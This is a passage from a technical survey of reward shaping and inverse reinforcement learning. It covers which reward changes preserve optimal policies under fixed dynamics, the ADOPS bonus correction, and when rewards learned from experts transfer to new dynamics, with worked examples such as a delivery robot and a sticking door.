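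*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) is closer to the 1999 question. Its states contain everything the agent has observed, and an added reward can depend on this whole history. The added reward must preserve the best way of learning across a range of tasks, and the theorem again allows only differences of potentials, now defined on histories. A history includes the actions that produced it, so different actions can never lead to the same next history. There are therefore no distinguishing actions wherever one action has several outcomes. The theorem doesn't need them because it still allows any dynamics for the underlying task, so it doesn't help a designer with narrower uncertainty. The proof also starts the agent in the state where the defect occurs, so it covers only defects in the first step. To cover a later defect, it would need an environment that can produce the earlier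 history.

One experiment by Lidayan and colleagues involves a narrow range of tasks. An agent has ten pulls on two levers, one of which pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and it doesn't know which is which. They trained agents to learn quickly which lever was better, with an extra reward equal to the number of pulls so far on whichever lever had paid out first. These agents stuck with that lever too often, even when it was the bad one, and never reached the best possible performance. When the same count was used as a potential, training still led to the optimal strategy, and performance improved sooner than without shaping.

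## What else may be changed when the dynamics are known and fixed?

If a designer knows the transition function τ exactly, including its probabilities, and will use the reward only in that environment, many more changes to the reward preserve optimal policies. The smallest group of these changes affects only the rewards for transitions that never occur under τ.

### Rewards for impossible transitions

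The delivery robot's reward function has 18 entries, one for each combination of three states, two actions and three next states. On dry ground, each action in each state has only one possible result, so only 6 of these transitions can occur. The designer may set the other 12 entries to any numbers without changing any return. For example, a reward of a million for choosing "deliver" at the Depot and reaching the Store has no effect, because delivering from the Depot always ends at the Office. On ice, "deliver" has two possible results at the Store, so 7 transitions can occur and the designer may set the other 11 entries freely.

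Skalse and colleagues distinguish impossible transitions from unreachable ones, which start in states the agent can never get to. Rewards for unreachable transitions don't affect the expected return from where the agent starts, but they affect which action is best in those states. Skalse and Abate avoid this complication by assuming that the agent can reach every state. The same assumption holds for the rest of this section.

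### Moving reward between outcomes of one action

On the icy road, delivering from the Store earns 10 if the robot arrives and 0 if it slips, each with probability ½. Now swap the two amounts, so that the robot earns 10 for slipping and nothing for arriving. The value v of delivering from the Store becomes

v = ½ × 0 + ½ × (10 + ½v),

which again gives v = 6.67. No other value changes either, so the robot behaves exactly as before, although its reward now looks absurd.

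This is a redistribution over next states. Two rewards differ by redistribution under τ if they have the same average for every state and action:

Σ τ(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = Σ τ(s'|s,a) R₁(s,a,s').

The reward for a rare outcome can change a lot without changing the average reward, if the rewards for more likely outcomes change slightly to compensate. If the robot slips only 10% of the time, the designer can lower the reward for arriving by 1 and raise the reward for slipping by 9. An impossible outcome has no weight in the average, so being free to choose its reward is a special case of redistribution.

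Redistribution leaves Q^π(s,a) unchanged for every policy π, because the Bellman equation contains only the average reward. The converse also holds. Anyone who knows Q^π and τ can recover that average, because

Σ τ(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s') = Q^π(s,a) − γ Σ τ(s'|s,a) V^π(s').

Skalse and colleagues proved that the action values of a single policy determine the reward up to redistribution. Potential shaping lowers every action value in a state s by Φ(s), so it is a redistribution only if Φ is zero everywhere.

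Redistribution moves reward between next states, so it requires a reward that depends on the next state. In a deterministic environment, it can change rewards only on impossible transitions, which is why potential shaping was the only safe term on the possible ones.

### Every change that preserves the policy ordering

Skalse and Abate proved that, under a fixed τ, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. The order in which a designer applies these changes doesn't matter, so we can always write the result as

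R₂(s,a,s') = λR₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + Z(s,a,s'),

where λ is positive and Z averages to zero over next states for every state and action.

Scaling and shaping preserve the ordering under any dynamics, and Z contributes nothing on average.

The proof of the other direction has two steps. First, suppose R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way. For any two policies and any weight between 0 and 1, there is a third policy whose expected discounted visits to each transition are the weighted average of theirs, so policies can be mixed as lotteries over trajectories were earlier. If a policy has the same return under R₁ as a mixture of the best and worst policies, it also has the same return as that mixture under R₂. Each policy's return under R₂ is therefore a linear function of its return under R₁, with a positive slope λ.

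Second, let D = R₂ − λR₁. Every policy now has the same expected return under D. Take a policy π that chooses every action with some probability and so visits every state. If some action were better under D than π's average in that state, choosing it more often would raise the return, which is impossible. Every action must therefore be worth exactly V^π(s):

Σ τ(s'|s,a) [D(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')] = V^π(s).

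When Φ = −V^π, D has the same average as the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so D is that shaping term plus a redistribution.

When τ is known, the theorem also determines which terms can be added to every reward without changing the optimal policies. All policies are tied when the original reward is zero, and the added term must keep them tied, so it has to be a shaping term plus a redistribution. For example, suppose the added term is a reward of 1 for rain after Dawn, and it rains with probability p. The designer can redistribute this into a reward of p in either kind of weather, which is potential shaping with Φ(Dawn) = −p.

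The two ways of rewarding one action, 1 for slipping and 0.5 for arriving or the reverse, also fit the formula, with a redistribution and a scaling factor that depend on the ice.

### How much of a reward function affects the ordering

With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries. A potential has one number per state, so potential shaping can change the reward in 10 independent directions. Each of the 40 combinations of state and action has 10 entries, and redistribution must preserve only their average, which leaves 9 free and gives another 360 directions. The two groups don't overlap, so 370 of the 400 dimensions have no effect on how policies compare.

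| | Delivery robot | 10 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the reward function | 18 | 400 |
| Free through potential shaping | 3 | 10 |
| Free through redistribution | 12 | 360 |
| Left to determine the ordering | 3 | 30 |

These numbers are the same for every transition function, but the kind of redistribution varies. For the robot on dry ground, all 12 free directions change the reward only on impossible transitions. On ice, 11 of them do, and the twelfth moves reward between slipping and arriving.

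The remaining 30 can also be counted from the policies, and Skalse and Abate base their proof on this count. A policy has three free probabilities in each of the 10 states, because the four must add up to 1. Its expected return is a sum over transitions of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. Skalse and Abate show that these visit counts vary in exactly 30 independent directions as the policy varies. Only the parts of the reward along those directions can make one policy better than another. Shaping and redistribution together account for the other 400 − 30 = 370.

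Positive scaling removes one more degree of freedom, because only the proportions between the 30 remaining numbers matter.

A designer can calculate these numbers. Fix any reference policy π and work out the advantage of each action, which is how much better it is than π's average in that state:

A^π(s,a) = Σ τ(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')] − V^π(s).

There are 40 advantages, but their average under π is zero in each state, so only 30 of them can be chosen freely. Skalse and Abate use the same formula to bring rewards into a standard form. Two rewards rank all policies the same way under τ exactly when the advantages under one are a positive multiple of those under the other.

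If the reference policy for the robot on dry ground is to deliver in every state, then "deliver" always has an advantage of zero, and only the advantages of "shuttle" can be nonzero.

| Reward | Depot | Store | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Original doubled | 2 | −16 | 0 |
| Shaped, Φ(Store) = 10 | 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Payment of 4 for staying in the Store | 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Bonus of 5, Depot to Store | 6 | −8 | 0 |

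The first four rewards pass the test. The bonus fails it, even though the fetching policy is still the best, because 6 and −8 are not a positive multiple of 1 and −8.

### Keeping only the optimal policies

Often a designer cares only about which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate describe all the rewards that have the same optimal policies as R₁ under a fixed τ. R₂ is one of them exactly when there is a function ψ that assigns a number to each state and satisfies

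Σ τ(s'|s,a) [R₂(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when action a is optimal in s under R₁.

If the condition holds, the maximum of the left side over all actions is ψ(s), so ψ satisfies the Bellman equation for R₂. That equation has only one solution, so ψ is the optimal value function of R₂, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the condition holds when ψ is the optimal value function of R₂.

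To construct a new reward function from this condition, the designer finds the optimal actions under R₁ and chooses any number ψ(s) for each state. An optimal action gets an average reward of ψ(s) − γ Σ τ(s'|s,a) ψ(s'). Any other action gets any average reward less than the formula gives for that action. The rewards for individual next states can take any values that produce these averages.

Suppose that there is exactly one optimal action in each of the 10 states. The other three actions in each state then carry 30 penalties. To preserve the whole policy ordering, the penalties must stay in proportion to those under R₁. To preserve only the optimal policy, they just have to remain positive. Small changes to any of the 400 entries are then harmless, so these rewards fill a region with the full 400 dimensions. (Each tie between optimal actions imposes one exact equation and removes one dimension.)

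The recipe works for any choice of optimal actions. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies, and each is the only optimal policy for some region of reward functions.

### A reward that works only while the door does

Suppose a robot is either in the Yard or at the Dock, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. Both actions always succeed. The original reward R₁ is 2 for each step that starts at the Dock and 0 for each step that starts in the Yard. With γ = ½, the optimal policy is to move from the Yard to the Dock and stay there, which is worth 4 starting from the Dock and 2 starting from the Yard.

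To build another reward with the same optimal policy, we can choose a ψ that reverses the values of the two states, with ψ(Yard) = 10 and ψ(Dock) = 0. The optimal actions must then earn

- Yard, move: 10 − ½ × 0 = 10
- Dock, stay: 0 − ½ × 0 = 0.

For the others, we choose a penalty of 4 in the Yard and 1 at the Dock:

- Yard, stay: 10 − ½ × 10 − 4 = 1
- Dock, move: 0 − ½ × 10 − 1 = −6.

R₂ gives these amounts whatever the next state is. The robot still moves to the Dock and stays there, although being at the Dock is now worth 0 and being in the Yard is worth 10.

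The ordering of the other policies has changed. If the robot is equally likely to start in either place, always staying and always moving are both worth 2 under R₁. Under R₂, always staying is worth 1 and always moving is worth 4.

Now suppose the dynamics change so that the Dock's door sticks half the time when the robot tries to enter, and the robot then stays in the Yard. The table gives Q\* before and after this change.

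| State and action | R₁, door works | R₂, door works | R₁, door sticks | R₂, door sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard, move | 2 | 10 | 1.33 | 13.6 |
| Yard, stay | 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 7.8 |
| Dock, stay | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Dock, move | 3 | −1 | 2.67 | 0.8 |

Under R₁ the optimal policy is unchanged. Under R₂ the robot should now leave the Dock, because R₂ gives a reward of 10 for every attempt to enter it, successful or not. Because the door sticks, the robot receives this reward more than once per visit to the Yard on average, which makes it worth losing 6 to go back out. A robot that follows R₂ earns a true return of only 2.4 from the Dock, whereas staying there would earn 4.

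Preserving the whole ordering of policies would not have prevented this. If the penalty in the Yard were 1 as well, both penalties would equal those under R₁, and R₂ would rank every policy as R₁ does while the door works. On every transition possible with a working door, R₂ would equal R₁ plus a shaping term with Φ(Yard) = −8 and Φ(Dock) = 4. But R₂ would still send the robot out of the Dock once the door sticks. For an attempt that leaves the robot in the Yard, which cannot happen while the door works, the shaping formula gives 4 but R₂ gives 10.

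### Correcting a bonus during training

Anyone who could follow this recipe exactly would already know the optimal actions and wouldn't need a shaped reward. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the agent estimate what the recipe requires while it learns. Their method, ADOPS, starts from any bonus F and adjusts it only where the bonus would change which actions are best.

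The agent keeps two sets of values. V_E and Q_E count only the true reward, while V_I counts only the bonus. In the ideal version of the method, all of them refer to policies that are optimal under the true reward. If several such policies exist, V_I belongs to the one that collects the most bonus. For each transition, ADOPS compares F with the threshold

c = V_E(s) − Q_E(s,a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s').

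The first two terms are the true return that the agent loses by choosing a, and the last two are the bonus it would forgo. If a is suboptimal under the true reward, the agent receives the smaller of F and c − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. If a is optimal, the agent receives the larger of F and c. Suboptimal actions therefore stay strictly worse, and optimal actions stay tied with each other.

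The delivery robot's bonus of 5 for driving from the Depot to the Store shows how the correction depends on the environment. On dry ground, driving to the Store is optimal and the threshold is 5, so the robot keeps the whole bonus. On ice, driving to the Store is worth 3.33 under the true reward, and delivering directly is worth 4. The threshold is 4 − 3.33 = 0.67, and ADOPS cuts the bonus to just below that. With the reduced bonus, driving to the Store is worth slightly less than 4, so the robot delivers directly.

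The practical version replaces the optimal values with those of the agent's current policy, estimated with neural networks. It counts an action as good if its true value is at least the current policy's average. Early in training several actions may pass this test, and the bonus can then favour the wrong one. The proof therefore assumes that the learning algorithm settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives another policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two. The correction makes the better of two actions at least as good as the other when the agent has settled on the worse one, and strictly better when it has settled on the better one. An agent that keeps trying both should therefore end up with the better action.

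Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent algorithm meets this condition. But while the agent follows the worse action, the better one may only tie with it, so an agent that has stopped exploring has no reason to switch. The proof also uses exact values, and extending it to neural networks requires assuming that their estimates converge. Bahrpeyma therefore treats the stability condition as an assumption about the implementation. Unlike the group's earlier conversions, ADOPS works in tasks that never end and accepts bonuses that depend on the agent's later actions.

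### Results in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores without an incentive to explore. All their agents learned with PPO and received a random network distillation bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus is known to distort behaviour in the game by leading agents to seek out danger. Most earlier work with the bonus clips each game reward to the range from −1 to 1. Forbes and colleagues instead divided rewards by 1,000, because clipping would make rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 equal and could itself change the optimal policy.

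The experiments compared ADOPS with the plain bonus and with three earlier ways of making a bonus safe. They also included a version of ADOPS that phases in the correction, because the value estimates are poor early in training. The table compares average true reward.

| Treatment of the bonus | Runs | Compared with the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 20 | |
| Taken back at the end of the episode | 1 per version | Never scored |
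| Taken back one step later | 10 per version | Worse (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031) |
| Faded out by the middle of training | 20 | Worse (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Better |
| ADOPS, correction phased in | 20 | Better (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPS, phased in, half the bonus | 20 | Better |

Taking back the whole bonus at the end failed because a final deduction that cancels an early bonus must also undo the discounting in between. An episode can last 4,500 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the deduction can reach about 10¹⁹. The agents almost immediately settled on standing still. Taking each bonus back after one step avoids such large deductions, but it also removes the encouragement almost as soon as the agent receives it.

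Behboudian and colleagues fade the bonus out during training. Agents trained this way did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. In this game the agent still needed the bonus in the second half of training. Part of the early success probably came from reducing a bonus that was too large to begin with, since ADOPS agents with half the bonus also learned faster than the other ADOPS agents.

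All three versions of ADOPS clearly beat the fading method (p < 0.0001). The evidence that they beat the plain bonus is much weaker. Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for the version with the phased-in correction, and a p-value of 0.038 for the best of three versions in one game could easily be luck. That version also applies the full correction only at the end of training, so for most of it the agent learns from a reward that may favour the wrong policies.

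### Why this is compatible with the 1999 theorem

Forbes and colleagues prove that some safe terms are not potential-based, using F = R as their example. The 1999 theorem requires the added term to be fixed in advance, but neither F = R nor a bonus corrected by ADOPS is. ADOPS corrects the bonus using values that depend on both the true reward and the dynamics, so the added term changes with the task.

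If the designer saved the corrected bonus from dry ground and reused it on ice, the robot would receive the full 5 for driving to the Store and would choose the wrong policy. To avoid this, the agent has to re-estimate the values in the new environment and recalculate the correction. ADOPS uses estimates from the agent's own experience instead of the further assumptions about the MDP that Ng and colleagues allowed for, and its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

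## When does a reward learned under one set of dynamics work under another?

If two rewards lead an expert to behave identically in the training environment, an IRL algorithm can't distinguish them using demonstrations from there and may return either one. This means it can't detect the reward changes from the previous section that preserve optimal policies under fixed dynamics, and some of those changes alter the optimal policies when the dynamics are different.

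How much of the reward can be inferred from an expert's behaviour depends on how the expert chooses actions. Skalse and Abate analyse the three kinds of expert that IRL methods most often assume. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s,a)) for a known constant β, so better actions are more likely. An entropy-regularised expert maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, while an optimal expert reveals only which actions are best. Either kind of information is enough to find an optimal policy in the training environment. Under other dynamics, potential shaping still preserves the optimal policies, but redistribution can change them.

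### Two rewards on a slippery grid

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent that can try to move up, down, left or right on a grid whose edges wrap around, so leaving on the right brings it back on the left. During training the ground is slippery, and an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other actions slip in the same way. After training, every move is exact. The rewards depend only on where the agent lands relative to where it was, and the following numbers produce the effect they describe.

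| Actual movement | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, trying to go right earns 1 on average under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. All three kinds of expert would therefore behave the same way under R₁ as under R₂.

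On exact ground the agent never moves diagonally, and for straight moves R₂ is the negative of R₁. If the expert was pursuing R₁ but the learner returned R₂, an agent optimizing R₂ there goes left forever. With γ = 0.9, it collects a discounted total of −10 under R₁, when it could have collected 10 by going right.

The result is the same when the two environments are almost identical. Suppose the agent slips diagonally only 1% of the time during training. R₂ can still give −1 for moving straight right if it gives 199 for slipping to the right, because 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1.

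### Theorems 52 and 53

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 52 that for any two different transition functions τ₁ and τ₂, even ones that differ in only one state, there are two rewards that produce the same expert behaviour under τ₁ but have different optimal policies under τ₂. Their only assumption about the expert is that redistribution under τ₁ doesn't change its behaviour there, which is true of all three kinds of expert.

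To see why, take a state s and an action a for which the two transition functions give different probabilities. Since neither list of probabilities is a multiple of the other, there is a term D(s,a,s') that averages 0 under τ₁ and 1 under τ₂. Add kD to any reward R. Under τ₁ nothing changes. Under τ₂, choosing a in s now earns k more on average. If k is large and positive, every optimal policy chooses a in s, and if k is large and negative, none does. Both versions of the reward explain the expert's behaviour equally well. (The agent must have another action available in s and be able to reach s.)

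Theorem 53 concerns how far apart such rewards can be, as measured by the STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which compares two rewards under a given transition function and discount factor. The calculation replaces each reward with the one of smallest Euclidean length among all rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution, treating a reward's entries as coordinates. It then divides each replacement by its length, which removes positive scaling. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

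The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the standardised rewards are opposites, so that the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Skalse and Abate measure the loss from optimising the wrong reward relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy. They prove upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, each proportional to the distance.

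Theorem 53 makes the same assumptions as Theorem 52 and states that, whatever the true reward is, some pairs of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour under τ₁ have a distance under τ₂ that is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. For example, R + kD and R − kD approach exact opposites under τ₂ as k grows, because R matters less and less relative to kD.

This argument requires k to be as large as necessary, which the theorems allow because they don't limit the size of rewards. If rewards are bounded, similar dynamics offer some protection. For example, if no entry exceeds 10 in absolute value and the agent slips 1% of the time, two reward functions that differ only by redistribution can differ by at most about 0.2 for a straight move. Skalse and Abate suggest a related solution, in which the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards. The learner would then be unlikely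 to infer a bonus of 199 for a rare slip.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem if the learned reward includes potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 100 in one state adds 90 when the agent enters that state and subtracts 100 when it leaves. If the agent leaves one step later, the deduction is worth 90 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. For a new agent with γ = 0.95, the deduction is worth 95, so each one-step visit reduces its return by 5, measured from the time of entry.

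### Rewards that ignore the next state

Skalse and Abate note that if rewards depend only on the state and the action, no two of them differ by redistribution alone, and Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. This helps only if both the learned reward and the true reward have this form. On the slippery grid, a learner restricted to such rewards would find a reward of 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. On exact ground, that reward works if the true reward is R₁, but its signs are reversed if the true reward is R₂.

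A learned reward may not transfer even when the true reward has the right form, because the learned reward can contain a shaping term averaged over the training environment's next states. The Yard and Dock reward with Φ(Yard) = −8 and Φ(Dock) = 4 contained such a term, and it failed once the door stuck.

In 2017 Fu and colleagues described this problem as a reward "entangled" with the dynamics, and tried to solve it by making the learned reward depend on the state alone. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains an agent and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's, and the agent learns to make its own look like the expert's. The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

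exp f(s,a,s') / [exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)],

where π is the agent's current policy. If f can be any function of the state and action, it converges to the advantage of each action for the expert. An agent that maximises this reward elsewhere just copies what the expert did in the training environment. Fu and colleagues therefore gave f a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The learner keeps g as the reward and discards h, which absorbs the shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g provably equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant.

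Their first transfer theorem assumes that the true reward and the learned one both depend only on the state, and that the learned one explains an entropy-regularised expert's behaviour in the training environment. It also assumes the dynamics are "decomposable", meaning that knowing the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state is enough to separate the two. Under these assumptions, the learned reward gives the right policy under all dynamics.

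For deterministic dynamics the reason is short. Two state-only rewards r and r' that explain the same behaviour satisfy

r'(s) = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every state s' that the agent can reach from s in one step. Since r'(s) doesn't depend on s', all those next states must have the same potential. If such links connect all the states, the potential is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant. Fu and colleagues' example of sufficient dynamics is an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and each state also has a transition to itself. Every state then has the same potential as its neighbours.

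A chessboard on which the agent must always move to an adjacent square fails this condition. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so shaping with a potential of 1 on black squares and 0 on white ones adds a reward that depends only on the current square. With γ = 0.9, it adds 0.9 on each white square and −1 on each black one. While the agent must keep moving, these amounts cancel after discounting and its optimal behaviour doesn't change. If the agent can stay put in the next environment, waiting on a white square earns an extra 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9.

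When transitions are random, only the averages over next states have to match, so the learner must be able to separate those averages too. If a coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does, an entropy-regularised expert picks actions uniformly under every state-only reward, so its behaviour can't be used to tell those rewards apart. Cao and colleagues later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering action-independent rewards, which generalise this part of Fu and colleagues' work.

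Conversely, according to Fu and colleagues' second theorem, a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. As worded, the theorem covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is false for them, because adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward preserves the expert's behaviour under all dynamics but makes the reward depend on the next state. The theorem is correct if the learned reward may depend only on the state and the action. In an environment where actions have no effect on the next state, such a reward must be the same for every action in a given state, or the expert would prefer some actions to others.

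Fu and colleagues first tested their method on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant. In continuous control tasks, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new agent under substantially different dynamics. State-only rewards led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that did not account for shaping failed. When the environment stayed the same, adversarial IRL did about as well as GAIL, which imitates an expert without recovering a usable reward.

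Making the reward depend only on the state solves the problem only if the state contains everything the reward depends on. The delivery robot earns more for reaching the Office from the Store than from the Depot. A function of the robot's location alone can't express that difference, but a function of the state could if the state also recorded whether the robot was carrying a parcel.

### What a second environment adds

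Another way to narrow down the reward is to watch the same expert under different dynamics. Suppose the expert is entropy-regularised and the reward depends on the state and the action. Let α be the known weight of the bonus for unpredictability. Such an expert's choices satisfy α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where both values include the bonus. Writing Q in terms of the reward and rearranging gives

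R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s'|s,a) v(s').

Cao and colleagues proved that v can be any function of the state, which is why one environment leaves one number per state unknown.

Now the expert acts on the same reward under τ₁ and τ₂, and the learner sees the policies π₁ and π₂. The reward must satisfy both equations:

R(s,a) = α log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ Σ τ₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')

R(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ Σ τ₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s').

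Suppose another reward R' also explains both policies, with functions v₁' and v₂'. Write w₁ = v₁' − v₁ and w₂ = v₂' − v₂. Subtracting R from R' in each environment removes the policies:

R'(s,a) − R(s,a) = w₁(s) − γ Σ τ₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s')

R'(s,a) − R(s,a) = w₂(s) − γ Σ τ₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s').

The left sides are the same, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

w₁(s) − w₂(s) − γ Σ [τ₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') − τ₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s')] = 0.

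There is one such equation for each state-action pair, so n states and k actions give nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Setting w₁ and w₂ to the same constant always solves these equations, so their coefficient matrix has rank at most 2n − 1. If the rank is exactly 2n − 1, there are no other solutions, and R' differs from R only by a constant. If the rank is lower, some reward that differs from R by more than a constant also explains both policies.

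The robot's sticking door meets this condition. Let τ₁ be the dynamics with a working door, and let the door stick with probability p under τ₂. The equation for staying in the Yard gives w₁(Yard) = w₂(Yard), and the one for staying at the Dock gives w₁(Dock) = w₂(Dock), so the subscripts can go. The equation for moving from the Yard to the Dock then becomes

γp [w(Yard) − w(Dock)] = 0.

For any p above zero, w is the same in both states, and only a constant remains unknown. An observer who sees how the expert acts with both doors can therefore rule out the reward that failed once the door stuck.

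A second environment doesn't always resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Adding one-way streets to the chessboard would change the dynamics, but the same potential fits both environments as long as every move changes the colour of the square. An environment in which the agent can stay on the same square would resolve the ambiguity.

Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two different discount factors, as well as two transition functions, can determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues studied the case of several experts in 2022. These results assume that the learner knows the expert's policies exactly and, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, that the dynamics are ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state.

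Many more than two environments are needed if the reward also depends on the next state. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, each environment provides at most 30 numbers. Two environments can be enough to determine a state-action reward, which has 39 unknowns (40 entries, less the constant). A reward that also depends on the next state has 400 dimensions, and determining the 390 that remain after setting aside potential shaping takes at least 13 environments.

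### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes unlimited data. A door that sticks once in a thousand attempts satisfies it as fully as one that sticks half the time, but with limited data an observer would learn much less from the door that rarely sticks.

While the door works, the reward that failed when the door stuck differs from the true one by shaping, so the expert behaves the same under both. If the door sticks with probability p, the difference between the two rewards has the same effect on behaviour as a difference of 6p in the reward for trying to enter the Dock. This difference is 0.06 at p = 0.01, which an observer would need many demonstrations to notice, and 3 at p = ½, which is enough to send a robot the wrong way. A learner could therefore watch the expert with a door that never sticks and one that rarely does, satisfy the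 rank condition, and still return a reward that fails when the door sticks often.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turned this into a general measure in 2024. For each transition function, the reward changes that leave the expert's behaviour unchanged form a linear subspace, and principal angles measure how closely two such subspaces align. Both subspaces contain the constant shifts. If the angle is small in some other direction, then some reward change has no effect on the expert's behaviour in one environment and almost none in the other. A learner with limited data can easily get that part of the reward wrong, and behaviour in a third environment may depend on it. Their sufficient conditions for a reward learned from demonstrations to transfer therefore depend on how much the environments differ by this measure, not only on whether they differ.

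### Choosing where to watch the expert

A learner that can choose between environments should pick the ones that reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, develops a method for this. In each round, the learner chooses one environment from a fixed set and receives demonstrations from it. After a warm-up in which it visits all the environments in turn, it picks the one that would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

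The method assumes an entropy-regularised expert and a reward that is linear in known features of the state and action. If the learner has the wrong value for the expert's randomness, the error bound includes an extra term that grows with the expert's suboptimality. The learner must also know or be able to simulate each available transition function, because it computes the best policy under each one. Under these assumptions, and after a long enough warm-up, the largest loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An additional error can remain in a new environment, because the available environments may not reveal the part of the reward that matters there.

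One experiment used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments. In one kind of training set, every pair of environments differed strongly, and in the other the differences were uneven. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded its worst loss. The table gives the averages over 20 runs, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Strong differences | Uneven differences |
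|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Watching the expert in several environments helped most when the environments all differed strongly, and choosing among them added little in that case. The choice mattered more when the differences were uneven, because some environments were then nearly redundant. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's policy, even though transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward instead of a policy. The version without a warm-up did best in both columns, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

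In another test, the learner chose from 100 mazes. When it chose actively, without a warm-up, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it visited the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularised expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach give the same reward. This inference depends on the expert being entropy-regularised, because an optimal expert without this regularisation could behave in any way when the rewards are equal.

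In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues give the choice to a teacher instead. The teacher knows the true reward and the dynamics of all the training environments, but not the environments in which the agent will later work. Its error-free feedback can be demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, corrections or emergency stops. The reward is again linear in known features.

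Even unlimited feedback from one environment can provably leave the reward ambiguous. That feedback constrains the reward only along directions in which the features of possible trajectories differ. If another environment adds a new direction, some wrong reward fits all the feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. One method therefore first picks environments that together cover as many of these constraints as possible, then picks the feedback within them.

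The tests used 6 × 6 grids and a navigation task with lava, with 50 environments each, 10 of them held out for testing. In the held-out grids, agents taught this way lost nothing with any type of feedback, and in the lava task they lost almost nothing. Agents that received the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. With demonstrations, the method used an average of 4.3 grid environments, compared with 5.2 for random teaching, so the gain came more from choosing the right environments than from using more of them. However, the lava task had only four reward features, which leaves far less to identify than a separate reward for each state and action. A teacher who knows the true reward could also give the agent that reward directly if the agent could read it, so the results are most relevant to people who know what they want but can't write it down.

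### When there is only one environment to learn from

Often nobody can watch the expert anywhere else. Extra knowledge about the reward can then replace the second environment. Suppose that the reward for one action a₀ is known to be 0 in every state. Setting R(s,a₀) = 0 in the formula for an entropy-regularised expert gives

v(s) = γ Σ τ(s'|s,a₀) v(s') − α log π(a₀|s).

For γ below 1 this has exactly one solution, which determines the reward for every other action.

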